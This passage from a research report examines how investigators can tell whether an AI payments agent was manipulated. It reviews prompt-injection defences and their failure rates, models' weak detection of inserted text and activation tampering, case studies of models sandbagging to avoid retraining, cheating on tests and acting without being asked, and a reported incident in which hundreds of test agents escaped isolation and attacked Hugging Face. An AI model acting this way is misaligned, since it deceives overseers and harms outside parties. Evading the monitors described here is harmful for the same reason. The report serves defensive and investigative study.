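He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard with any of four models, though the defence reduced completed tasks by about 3% and doubled the number of tokens used. When attackers could study each defence and adapt to it, 6.6% of attacks got past AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other leading defences. The tests excluded some cases, including those where the user had fully delegated a decision to outside text. This is a reasonable limit for a defence, but influence and authority are especially hard to tell apart in those cases.

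Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on pairs of calls to the same function, one authorised and the other not. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judging model was stricter with the unauthorised calls, as it should be, but 57.5% of them never reached it because they reappeared exactly in the rerun, compared with 29.2% of the authorised calls.

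AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their work on 14 tasks. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. AttriGuard seems useful as a defence, even though a single blocked call is weak evidence that the action was unauthorised.

### Removing the suspect text

The most direct way to test a text's effect is to delete it and run the agent again. The methods for tracing a memory entry's influence also work for any other passage, and they have the same trouble when either of two passages alone would be enough to cause the action.

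*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent while it is working. When the agent is about to take a privileged action, CausalArmor removes the user's request and each untrusted passage, one at a time, to measure how much the action depends on each. If the action depends more on an untrusted passage than on the request, CausalArmor cleans up that passage and hides the agent's earlier reasoning, in case the passage has already affected it.

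Ahad and colleagues investigated whether a score of this kind can separate authorised actions from unauthorised ones. They reconstructed CausalArmor's calculation from its published description, in which

score = support from the user's request − support from outside text

and a lower score looks more like an attack. They then wrote 24 test cases in two versions. In one version the user supplied a detail that the action needed, such as an account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplied the same detail. The action, its effect and the user's permission were identical.

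The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases when the detail came from the tool, with both models that Ahad and colleagues used for scoring. Unauthorised actions scored closer to "attack" than authorised ones on average, so the score carries some information about attacks. But the harmless change of source moved the score further, on average, than a change from an authorised action to an unauthorised one. When they set the threshold so that no authorised action triggered the alarm, the alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

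The score measures influence, and it correctly showed that influence had moved from the user to the tool. In all four histories, the clerk's request on Friday didn't contain an account number, so the agent had to get the new one from somewhere else. Removal can identify which document the number came from, but somebody then has to find out who wrote that document and what they were entitled to ask for.

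### Comparing the request, the reasoning and the action

An investigator can also look for mismatches without rerunning anything. Monitors such as AlignmentCheck already compare an agent's actions with the user's request. A person with access to the full written reasoning can also check whether it leads to the action, and whether the documents it mentions exist and contain what the agent claims.

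Checking the documents could tell an investigator a lot. If the agent wrote that "supplier 417's notice gives a new account", but the only notice in the window came from the other firm, the investigator has found the mix-up. Friday's one-line summary mentions no document, so the investigator has nothing to check.

Authorised and unauthorised actions are harder to tell apart when the context window contains conflicting material. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the text with the most influence on an action and applies written rules to that text. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including those where the agent had stuck to the user's request.

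*ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that checks each important action against the evidence the agent has gathered. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 320 attacks on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads, and the system did better on it than eight other defences. Checking the evidence suits a payments agent better than comparing its actions with the request alone, since "pay this week's invoices" neither requires nor forbids a change of bank details. But the evidence may be false. If the agent changed the account because of the saved note, the note would appear to justify the change.

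### Applying the tests to supplier 417

Suppose that each history happened separately, with only its own suspect text in the context window. From the way each test works, an investigator should expect roughly these results:

| Test | Genuine letter | Hidden line | False note | Mix-up of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted, if the label survived in memory | Untrusted |
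| Request hidden (MELON) | Alarm if the letter asks for an update | Alarm | Probably an alarm | Alarm if the notice asks for an update |
| Commands weakened (AttriGuard) | Change remains | Change disappears | Change probably remains | Change remains |
| Suspect text removed | Points to the letter | Points to the line | Points to the note | Points to the notice |
| Request, reasoning and action compared | No mismatch | Possible mismatch, if the reasoning mentions the line | No mismatch | Mismatch, if the reasoning cites the notice |

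Simple provenance labels do not distinguish any of the four histories from one another. Rewriting the commands to weaken them distinguishes the hidden line from the other three, because only the hidden line depends entirely on being an order. The false note also includes an order ("Update the record when the next invoice arrives"), but it states a supposed fact too, which would survive the rewriting.

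The results of hiding the request are less predictable. Hiding it distinguishes the hidden line and the note from the letter and the notice only if the letter and the notice are plain announcements. Both MELON and AttriGuard also depend on how the harness supplies memory, because they treat only tool results as suspect. If the harness put the note next to the clerk's request, MELON would probably hide both and miss the attack. AttriGuard would not weaken the note, which is another reason the change would remain.

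Comparison can separate the mix-up from the other three histories, but only if the agent names its source in its reasoning. Removal is the only test that distinguishes all six pairs of histories, because it identifies a different document in each history. But for both the letter and the note, it shows only that the agent relied on the document. The investigator can't use any of the five tests to determine that one was true and the other false.

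An investigator might learn more about the note from an hour with the company's other records than from a thousand reruns. If the harness logged the session that saved the note, the investigator can find the email the note came from and compare the sender's address with the one on file for supplier 417.

### A false fact from a trusted source

The hardest case is a forged letter that a clerk scans into supplier 417's file in good faith, and that has the same wording a genuine letter would have had. The context window is then the same as if the letter were genuine, so the model computes the same activations and has the same probability of changing the account.

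Every test in the table, and any probe such as TaskTracker, works from the context window, the model and the model's output. The forged and genuine letters differ only in who posted them, so all these methods must give the same results for both, apart from random variation, and a better detector wouldn't help.

This case counts as manipulation on the definition used here because an outsider with no authority over supplier 417's account changed what the agent did. Some people would disagree, since the agent reasoned well from a false premise, as a careful employee might have done, and the fraud's victim was the company. Their objection matters when choosing a defense. Retraining the model or filtering out instructions would do nothing about a forged letter, but a phone call to the supplier would expose it.

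False claims about the company's own decisions are easier to catch. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested emails that implied the agent had permission to act, although the user's instructions allowed it only to read. Current classifiers look for commands and familiar attack patterns, so they didn't detect these emails. One kind of safety training made the agent more likely to send messages despite the read-only instructions.

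A monitor could catch such a claim by comparing it with what the user had delegated. Similarly, if a document says that a manager has approved supplier 417's new account, the company can check its approval records. But its only record of where supplier 417 banks is the old account information that the letter claims to replace.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is manipulated, and that a detector catches 90% of those runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. (The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies from one agent to another.) In a million runs:

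- 100 runs are manipulated, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 runs are not, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 9,999.

The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A security team would have to investigate about 112 alarms to find one manipulated run. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 for half the alarms to be correct.

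These numbers are fair to existing monitors. AlignmentCheck raised few false alarms in the tests by Copty and colleagues, but if only 1 run in 10,000 contained a successful attack, only about 0.75% of its alarms would be correct. MELON would do worse if its rate of nine false alarms in 97 runs were typical. That rate may not be typical, since a payments agent might never receive a to-do list from a website.

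A second detector can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors like the one above were independent, and the company acted only when both raised an alarm, they would catch 81% of manipulated runs and wrongly flag 1 clean run in 10,000. About 45% of the joint alarms would be correct. But the results of Ahad and colleagues cast doubt on whether such detectors are independent. If both react to reliance on outside text, they will tend to raise false alarms about the same harmless runs, so the second will add little.

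The investigator of supplier 417 is in a better position than a team watching every run, because the investigator already knows from the phone call that the money went to the wrong account. Suppose half of such payments result from manipulation and half from honest mistakes. An alarm that is 90 times as likely in a manipulated run would then raise the probability of manipulation from 50% to about 99%.

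That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all clean runs, most of which are uneventful. An agent that mixes up two suppliers by mistake also relies on an outside document to do something nobody asked for, which is what many detectors are designed to catch. If the detector flagged 30% of honest mistakes, an alarm would be only three times as likely in a manipulated run as in a mistaken one, and the probability of manipulation would rise to 75%. A reliable figure would require testing the detector on honest mistakes as well as on attacks and ordinary runs.

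### What a better benchmark would need

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo can usually show that an attack succeeded. But when a run contains only one suspicious text, a detector that always picks the most suspicious text as the cause will look very accurate.

A better benchmark would put several suspicious texts in each context window, only one of which affects the agent's actions. Its designers would have to confirm this by running the agent many times with and without each text. Repeated runs usually can't show what caused one particular action, so the benchmark should use cases where removing one text almost always prevents the action.

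It would also need harmless runs in which outside text properly determines what the agent does. Ahad and colleagues' paired cases are a good model because they change where a detail comes from while keeping the action and the permission the same. But there are only 24 cases, and the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions in the comparison, so the cases don't show how often an agent would choose such actions itself. A useful set would include genuine changes of bank details, users who delegate decisions, and honest mistakes.

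A benchmark also needs many harmless runs to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. If a detector raises none in *n* harmless runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take around 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, whereas Copty and colleagues had 97 runs without an attack.

Finally, the benchmark should score detection separately from identifying the source. One detector might catch 90% of manipulated runs but identify the right text in only half of those, while another might catch 60% and always identify the right text. A company that wants to stop payments before they go out would probably prefer the first. The investigator of supplier 417 already knows that something went wrong and would learn more from the second.

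The benchmark should include some cases that are impossible to solve, such as a forged letter and a genuine one with identical wording. It should reward detectors for reporting that such cases can't be decided, because a confident label of manipulation for either letter would be a guess.

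## Can the agent itself tell that its reasoning was altered?

The investigator could also reopen the session later and ask the agent whether anyone tampered with its reasoning. The agent would answer, probably with confidence, but it would have little to go on except the transcript that the investigator is already reading.

In all four histories of supplier 417, the agent could also truthfully say that nobody had tampered with its reasoning. The letter, the hidden line and the other firm's notice came from outside, but the agent did its own reasoning about them, and it wrote the false note itself. An agent that correctly denied any tampering could still have acted on the hidden line or the false note.

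The question makes more sense for attacks that change what the agent itself has written or computed.

### Text, reasoning and activations

Whoever calls a model can often write the start of its reply for the model to continue, or add a complete earlier reply that the model never gave. Developers call such text a prefill. Someone with access to the payments agent's stored history could add "A clerk has confirmed supplier 417's new account by phone" and label it as the agent's own message.

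An attacker could also edit the written reasoning by deleting or adding steps, or by replacing the whole text. This is probably harder with Claude or Codex because their reasoning is encrypted.

Changing the activations doesn't change the text in the context window, so the logged input looks normal. To do this, an attacker must control the software that runs the model, which for a commercial service usually means being the provider or having broken into its systems.

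Detecting an alteration is different from resisting it. An agent detects inserted text if it correctly reports that it didn't write that text. It resists the text if it goes back to what it would have done without it. Given the false sentence about the phone call, the payments agent might report that the sentence doesn't look like its own and still pay the new account. Or it might ask a clerk to check the account without noticing that anyone had changed its messages.

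### Inserting opinions into a model's replies

This matters to researchers because many safety tests insert text into a model's response, as if the model had written it, to see how it continues. If the model recognises that it didn't write the text, the test may give the wrong result. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recognise this. Four of the paper's six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

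If the inserted text were harmful, a model might object to the harm without recognising that the text isn't its own. The researchers therefore used 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model seven rewordings of every question and kept only the questions where it chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences.

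The researchers then inserted text arguing for the other option. In some runs, this text was the start of the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence. In others, it was roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

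As controls, they asked the same question about untouched replies, and they also tried insertions that argued for the model's usual preference. The second control helps to separate recognising foreign text from recognising an unusual opinion. These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference:

| What the researchers inserted | Detected | Detected, but the model went along with it | Not detected, but the model returned to its preference |
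|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an untouched reply as altered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more of the inserted reasoning (89%), but four of the eight models caught almost none of it.

The last two columns add up to between 32% and 40%, the share of cases in which a model either detected the inserted text or resisted it, but not both. A model that returns to its old preference without mentioning the inserted text hasn't necessarily recognised it, since a model that favours indie games may simply argue its way back to them. Detection and resistance also depended on different things. When another model reworded the inserted text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended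 mostly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the inserted reasoning on serious questions about ethics and power-seeking, compared with 49% on harmless ones, but it was worse at detecting which text had been altered. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and untouched text) fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or apologised for its own supposed mistake, and it almost never identified the text as inserted. A payments agent might likewise apologise for the sentence about the phone call, and an investigator reading the log would then mistake the forgery for the agent's own error.

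### Clues that mislead the model

Better questions greatly improved detection. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning under the strongest questioning that Wang and colleagues tried. Letting the model reason before answering was especially effective.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the inserted text had a giveaway that an edit to real hidden reasoning wouldn't have. Anthropic's service doesn't let outsiders insert text into a model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put it in the visible reply, inside a block labelled as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a block when answering a casual question. In 97% of the cases where it detected inserted reasoning and explained why, it cited an odd structure, mainly this label.

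A careful attacker could also remove stylistic clues. When the researchers wrote their insertions using five of the model's own replies as examples, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds of insertion. When they rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 detected 93% of them, but DeepSeek V3 accepted every one as its own.

Tests on longer agent runs turned up other misleading clues. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a programming run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful runs. In another test, the researchers' software accidentally added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

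Opus 4.5 also correctly denied writing 88% of a set of transcripts in which an agent misbehaved. But there were no genuine examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving for comparison, so we can't tell whether it recognised that the text wasn't its own or would deny any misbehaviour.

In a test of 14 models in ordinary conversations, several could identify replaced replies when asked. When simply told to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected. Warning Opus 4.5 in advance about inserted text raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points, but the warning also made it more suspicious of itself. Even when its earlier reply had not been altered, it abandoned its own stated preference 12% of the time, compared with 1% without the warning.

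### Edits to the reasoning itself

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can edit their actual reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models working on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered half of the reasoning texts, told the models that their reasoning might have been altered, and asked whether it had been. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

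The models usually did only a little better than chance. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were not significantly better than chance. In early trials without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

Models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This suggests that they look for anything odd in the text and have no special familiarity with their own reasoning. A second model or a person could also spot these changes.

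The researchers also told models that one step had been changed and asked which one. Accuracy was in the low single digits when the step had been deleted or paraphrased, but ranged from 42.5% to 89.5% when the change was an inserted step unrelated to the problem. But in a related test of whether models noticed an insertion at all, accuracy fell well below chance when the new step was on topic but didn't follow from the others.

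This is a problem in the supplier 417 case because a useful forgery would be on topic. A line such as "the new account matches the supplier's letter" would fit naturally into the agent's reasoning. However, Napa and colleagues cite informal experiments from 2025 in which models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted instructions or affected a decision, as the forged line would. Nobody has run these experiments on the leading commercial models, whose reasoning outsiders can't edit, and newer models may do better.

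### Switching words as the model writes

All of these tests ask the model whether something had been altered, and the question may push it towards saying yes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) instead tested whether models would react without being asked. As each of 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" in its answer with another word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text.

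The models wrote that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of the altered answers, depending on the model. They wrote that someone or something had switched a word in fewer than 0.1% of answers overall. More often they gave a false explanation. One model claimed it had been trying to be playful, and another blamed the odd word on a typing error in the user's question.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher for tokens to which the model gave a lower probability (−ln *p* for a token with probability *p*). For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each switch was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an unaltered answer. An increase of 0.54 means the tokens were typically about 1.7 times less likely.

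The alteration therefore had a measurable effect even when the model didn't mention it. This is weak evidence of awareness, because a sentence with "scarf" in the wrong place is harder to continue. The model with the largest increase remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its answers. An outside monitor with access to the token probabilities might make better use of this signal than the model does.

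The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a panel of other language models judged their reactions. Replacing every "the" is also a much cruder attack than changing one account number, which would leave the rest of the sentence easy to continue.

### Adding a concept to the activations

When someone changes the activations, the model has no altered text to reread, so a correct report would be better evidence that it has some access to its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out what such a report would need:

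- It has to be accurate.
- It has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
- That dependence has to be internal, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model has to register the state before reporting it. A model that blurts out "love" because someone has pushed it towards the word hasn't noticed anything.

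An agent that answers questions on Monday about Friday's transcript has trouble meeting the third requirement, because it could have inferred from the transcript nearly everything it reports.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models by adding a concept's activation pattern, such as the one for text in capital letters, to a model's activations while it was running. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected "thought" and what the thought was about. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In the capital-letters example, Opus 4.1 reported something unusual before the concept had affected its visible text, so it can't have detected the injection by reading that text.

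In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to its activations just before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for choosing it. The model evidently uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to write something. An attacker who could change both the text and the activations could therefore get the agent to accept forged text as its own.

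Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 75% were "apple", regardless of which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but lack reliable access to what it was.

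Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false alarm rates of several percent are still possible. Qwen also showed some tendency to say yes to any question. At many of the injection layers, it claimed that another model had received an injected thought as often as it claimed this about itself. Even in a setting where the effect seemed genuine, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real.

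A "no" may also leave out some information. When the models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in runs without an injection, and later layers then suppressed the difference. Reading the activations might therefore reveal more than reading only the answer.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) also finds that models can detect an injection that ended before they began to reply. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models had to identify which of ten positions in a text the researchers had disturbed, and all three scored above the 10% expected from guessing.

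The questions in these experiments give the model much more help than an agent would get at work. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts and will do so on half the trials, whereas an attacker wouldn't warn the payments agent about tampering.

### Changing what the model was asked to do

The least encouraging result comes from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026). Ou changed the activations of six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters so that they treated a different topic as the one the user had requested. A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would reason about quarks and write a haiku about them. When told to quote the request word for word, it would reply that the user had asked for a haiku about a quark.

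Across six models and eight pairs of topics, the models misreported the request in 47 of the 48 combinations. Four of the models wrote poems clear enough to score, and 95 of their 96 poems were about the wrong topic.

Warnings barely helped. Ou told the models that something was wrong, instructed them to reread the request, or stated the true topic outright. The models wrote about the true topic alone in at most 4% of cases, though they sometimes included both topics. When Ou instead typed the wrong topic into the request and left the activations unaltered, a plain-language correction worked in six of eight cases.

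In 29% of its warned runs, one of the models explained the conflict by claiming in its reasoning that the user had made a mistake, changed their mind or corrected themselves, none of which had happened. A monitor that read this reasoning without the original request would see what looked like an assistant politely helping a confused user. In the remaining warned runs, the model just asserted the wrong topic.

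Some of the usual internal evidence also looked normal. In the models where Ou measured attention, attention to the true topic was two to three times higher in altered runs than in ordinary ones, which an observer could easily mistake for diligence. Blocking that attention ruined the ordinary runs but had no effect on the altered ones. In a separate test, the attention heads that copy names still focused on the correct name while passing on the injected one. The logit lens could reveal the planted topic, but the investigator would have to recognise that nobody had asked for it.

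This seems to contradict Lindsey's results. Ou suggests that Lindsey's models could notice an added concept because it stood out against an intact request, whereas here the request itself had changed and the model had nothing to compare it with. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the models also differ greatly in size and training. Ou's study has a single author and nearly all of it concerns haiku. No one has shown the same effect in a large commercial model or an agent that handles money.

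The attack is also easy to catch from outside in one respect, because the log still contains the real request. If a similar change led the payments agent to write "the clerk asked me to update supplier 417's account", an investigator could check Friday's messages and see that the clerk hadn't asked for that. The agent can't reliably make that comparison itself.

### How much to trust the agent's answer

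Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that someone altered the agent's earlier messages, and the agent wrongly reports tampering in 0.5% of unaltered runs (both figures are invented). Suppose also that it detects 34% of alterations, as Opus 4.5 did with inserted reasoning. A report of tampering is then 68 times as likely after an alteration as without one, so it raises the odds of alteration from 1:19 to 68:19, a probability of about 78%.

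If the agent reports that its reasoning was not altered, the probability of tampering falls only from 5% to about 3.4%. With the 9% detection rate for a complete earlier reply, it falls to 4.6%. If the attacker has imitated the agent's style, a denial provides almost no evidence against tampering.

The figure of 68 depends heavily on the low false-alarm rate, which came from questions about games and gardens. Friday's payment went wrong, and some models tend to deny having written work that failed. If the agent would deny writing 20% of its own failed runs, a report of tampering would be only 1.7 times as likely after a real alteration as without one, and it would raise the probability of tampering from 5% to about 8%. To measure the false-alarm rate for failed payments, the investigator would have to ask the same model the same question about other failed payments where nobody had altered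 the reasoning.

An agent's claim that something is wrong deserves more trust than the details it gives. Qwen's apples and the invented stories about users show how readily a model gives a specific but baseless explanation. If the payments agent answered "yes, someone inserted the sentence about the phone call", the investigator should check that sentence but shouldn't assume it was the one inserted.

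Comparing records is a much better way to check for altered text than relying on the agent's opinion. If the harness stored each of the model's replies as it arrived, an investigator can compare those copies with the history the harness sent back in later requests. Any unexplained difference is evidence of an alteration, provided the attacker couldn't change the stored copies too.

Changed activations leave no such difference in the model's input. But a company that runs its own model could feed Friday's saved context to a clean copy of the model a few hundred times. If the clean copy almost never changed supplier 417's account, the text alone would not explain the agent's action well, and the company should examine the machine that ran the agent.

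## How well can investigators reconstruct an agent's reasons after an incident?

With Friday's saved context and a clean copy of the model, an investigator can repeat the payment to supplier 417 as an experiment. The investigator first preserves the trace before anything overwrites it, and lists the rival explanations, which here are the hidden line, the false note and the mix-up of names. The investigator then finds the step where the agent's behaviour changed, reruns the agent many times with and without one change to the situation, and compares how often it updates the account.

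### A model that reports wrongdoing

Aditya and Gerson, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, call investigating an agent's reasons after an incident "model incrimination". Suppose an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming, or it may have made a mistake, and the company needs a way to gather evidence for or against scheming. Aditya and Gerson practised this on open models in four invented situations.

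In one of them, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that the company's main client was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to track an ethnic minority. Nobody had asked the model to report anything, but in 65% of runs it added a warning to the email.

Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and the rate fell to 0%. The model was therefore reacting to that material, but it might have objected to the cruelty, the possible illegality or the risk to investors. They separated these with narrower changes:

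| Change to the situation | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance material replaced with mundane content | 0% |
| Surveillance of vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Sentence about an automated, rarely checked workflow removed | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Company based in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
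| Several major factors removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect of any single motive, but it wasn't the only one. The surveillance was the same each time, yet the model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlords in 11%. If the model's objection had been purely ethical, these rates should have varied less.

When the model had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in 100% of the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. An investigator who ranked the motives by how often the model mentioned them would have placed ethics, the strongest motive, third.

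### Enough runs, and a model that suspects a test

Aditya and Gerson also asked the model follow-up questions after 70 runs in which it had warned investors. If it warns them in 65% of runs, collecting 70 such runs takes about 108 attempts. With roughly 100 runs of each version, the difference between two rates in this range has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The falls to 0% and 35% are far too large to be chance, but the fall to 59% for Sweden could be. Establishing a 6-point difference would take at least 500 runs of each version.

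Even a precise figure for Sweden would have been misleading, because other reasons were masking the effect of the country. Once Aditya and Gerson removed several stronger influences, moving the company to Sweden cut the rate from 19% to 3%. One note about supplier 417 can hide the effect of its copy in the same way.

A model that realises it is being tested may do what it thinks the testers want. In fewer than 10% of runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and Aditya and Gerson excluded those runs from their analysis. They found that the model behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test, and conclude that it noticed the artificial setting but didn't adjust its behaviour to influence the result.

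This makes test awareness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The check only covers suspicions the model wrote down, and models often leave out what influenced them. The fall to 0% is also consistent with test awareness, because a shocking legal review is probably the most test-like thing in the files. A model that warned investors only because it suspected an ethics test would also have stopped when the review became mundane.

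### Edits that change the wrong thing

In another situation, DeepSeek R1 took a mathematics test after reading that if it scored above 50%, it would be retrained to remove its abilities instead of being released. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. This looks like self-preservation, but its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score.

Aditya and Gerson added a sentence stating that the aim was to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, or 35%. Someone who stopped there might have blamed self-preservation for the remainder. The reasoning showed, however, that R1 had often read the new sentence and argued its way around it. When they rewrote the situation more thoroughly, the rate fell to 4.2%, so most of the behaviour probably came from a misunderstanding. (The rewriting may also have made the threat less prominent,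 which is one reason they tried two quite different versions.)

An edit can also introduce a new influence. Kimi K2 Thinking, another open model, had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and could cheat by reading the file that contained the number. Describing the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment reduced cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual description also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The seriousness of the test may therefore have raised cheating by more than the 20 points measured.

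For supplier 417, an investigator could keep the structure of the context window the same by replacing the false note with a harmless one of similar length, such as a note about the supplier's preferred language. The investigator could then read the agent's reasoning from some of the reruns, where it is available, to check whether the agent had understood the change as intended.

### Where the behaviour turned

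Aditya and Gerson also used the secret-number task to look for a turning point in the model's reasoning. They took the recorded reasoning up to a given paragraph, had the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it cheated. If the rate jumps once a paragraph is included, something in that paragraph made the model more likely to cheat.

The first paragraph of Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning made a large difference to whether it cheated. The model cheated in 96 of 147 runs that continued from one first paragraph, and in 63 of 167 that continued from another. But the idea of cheating typically came up 88% of the way through its first stretch of reasoning, so an investigator reading the log would naturally think the model turned to cheating only then.

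The effect was even larger with Kimi K2.5, which had cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When Aditya and Gerson had the model continue from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. That paragraph discussed only the rules of the task and how to approach it, and didn't mention cheating. Aditya and Gerson suggest that models cheat more when they start by thinking about the test and its constraints instead of the problem.

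This technique makes rare behaviour much easier to study. If the payments agent changes an account in only 1 of 200 reruns, an investigator could start the reruns from the opening of Friday's reasoning and might see the change far more often. The results would explain what followed from that opening, but not why the model wrote it. The method also needs the full reasoning, so customers of closed models can rarely use it.

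### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could not rerun the main model. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

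Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to pass the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer, the software that would mark their work.

They argue that more answers wouldn't have solved the agents' problem, but details of the scorer might have. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw (the ExploitGym paper estimates 30% to 40%), and the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But the agents had read the paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way.

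As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were wrong. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. An observer who knew how the test worked but saw only the agents' actions would have found it very hard to infer this motive, because it rested on a false belief. The evidence for it came from the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other.

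Wijk and colleagues also had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several:

| Motive in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
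| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model was limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60% of agents and solutions or records to about 30%. Fortune's account was therefore incomplete, but most of the agents did show an interest in what it described. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might want the record of another attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

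The transcripts also show that many agents understood the attack was forbidden, a question that the public facts about EchoLeak left open. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on.

### How the investigators read the records

Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search all of the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each kind, the model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance. The investigators then read a selection themselves. The computing would have cost about $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free.

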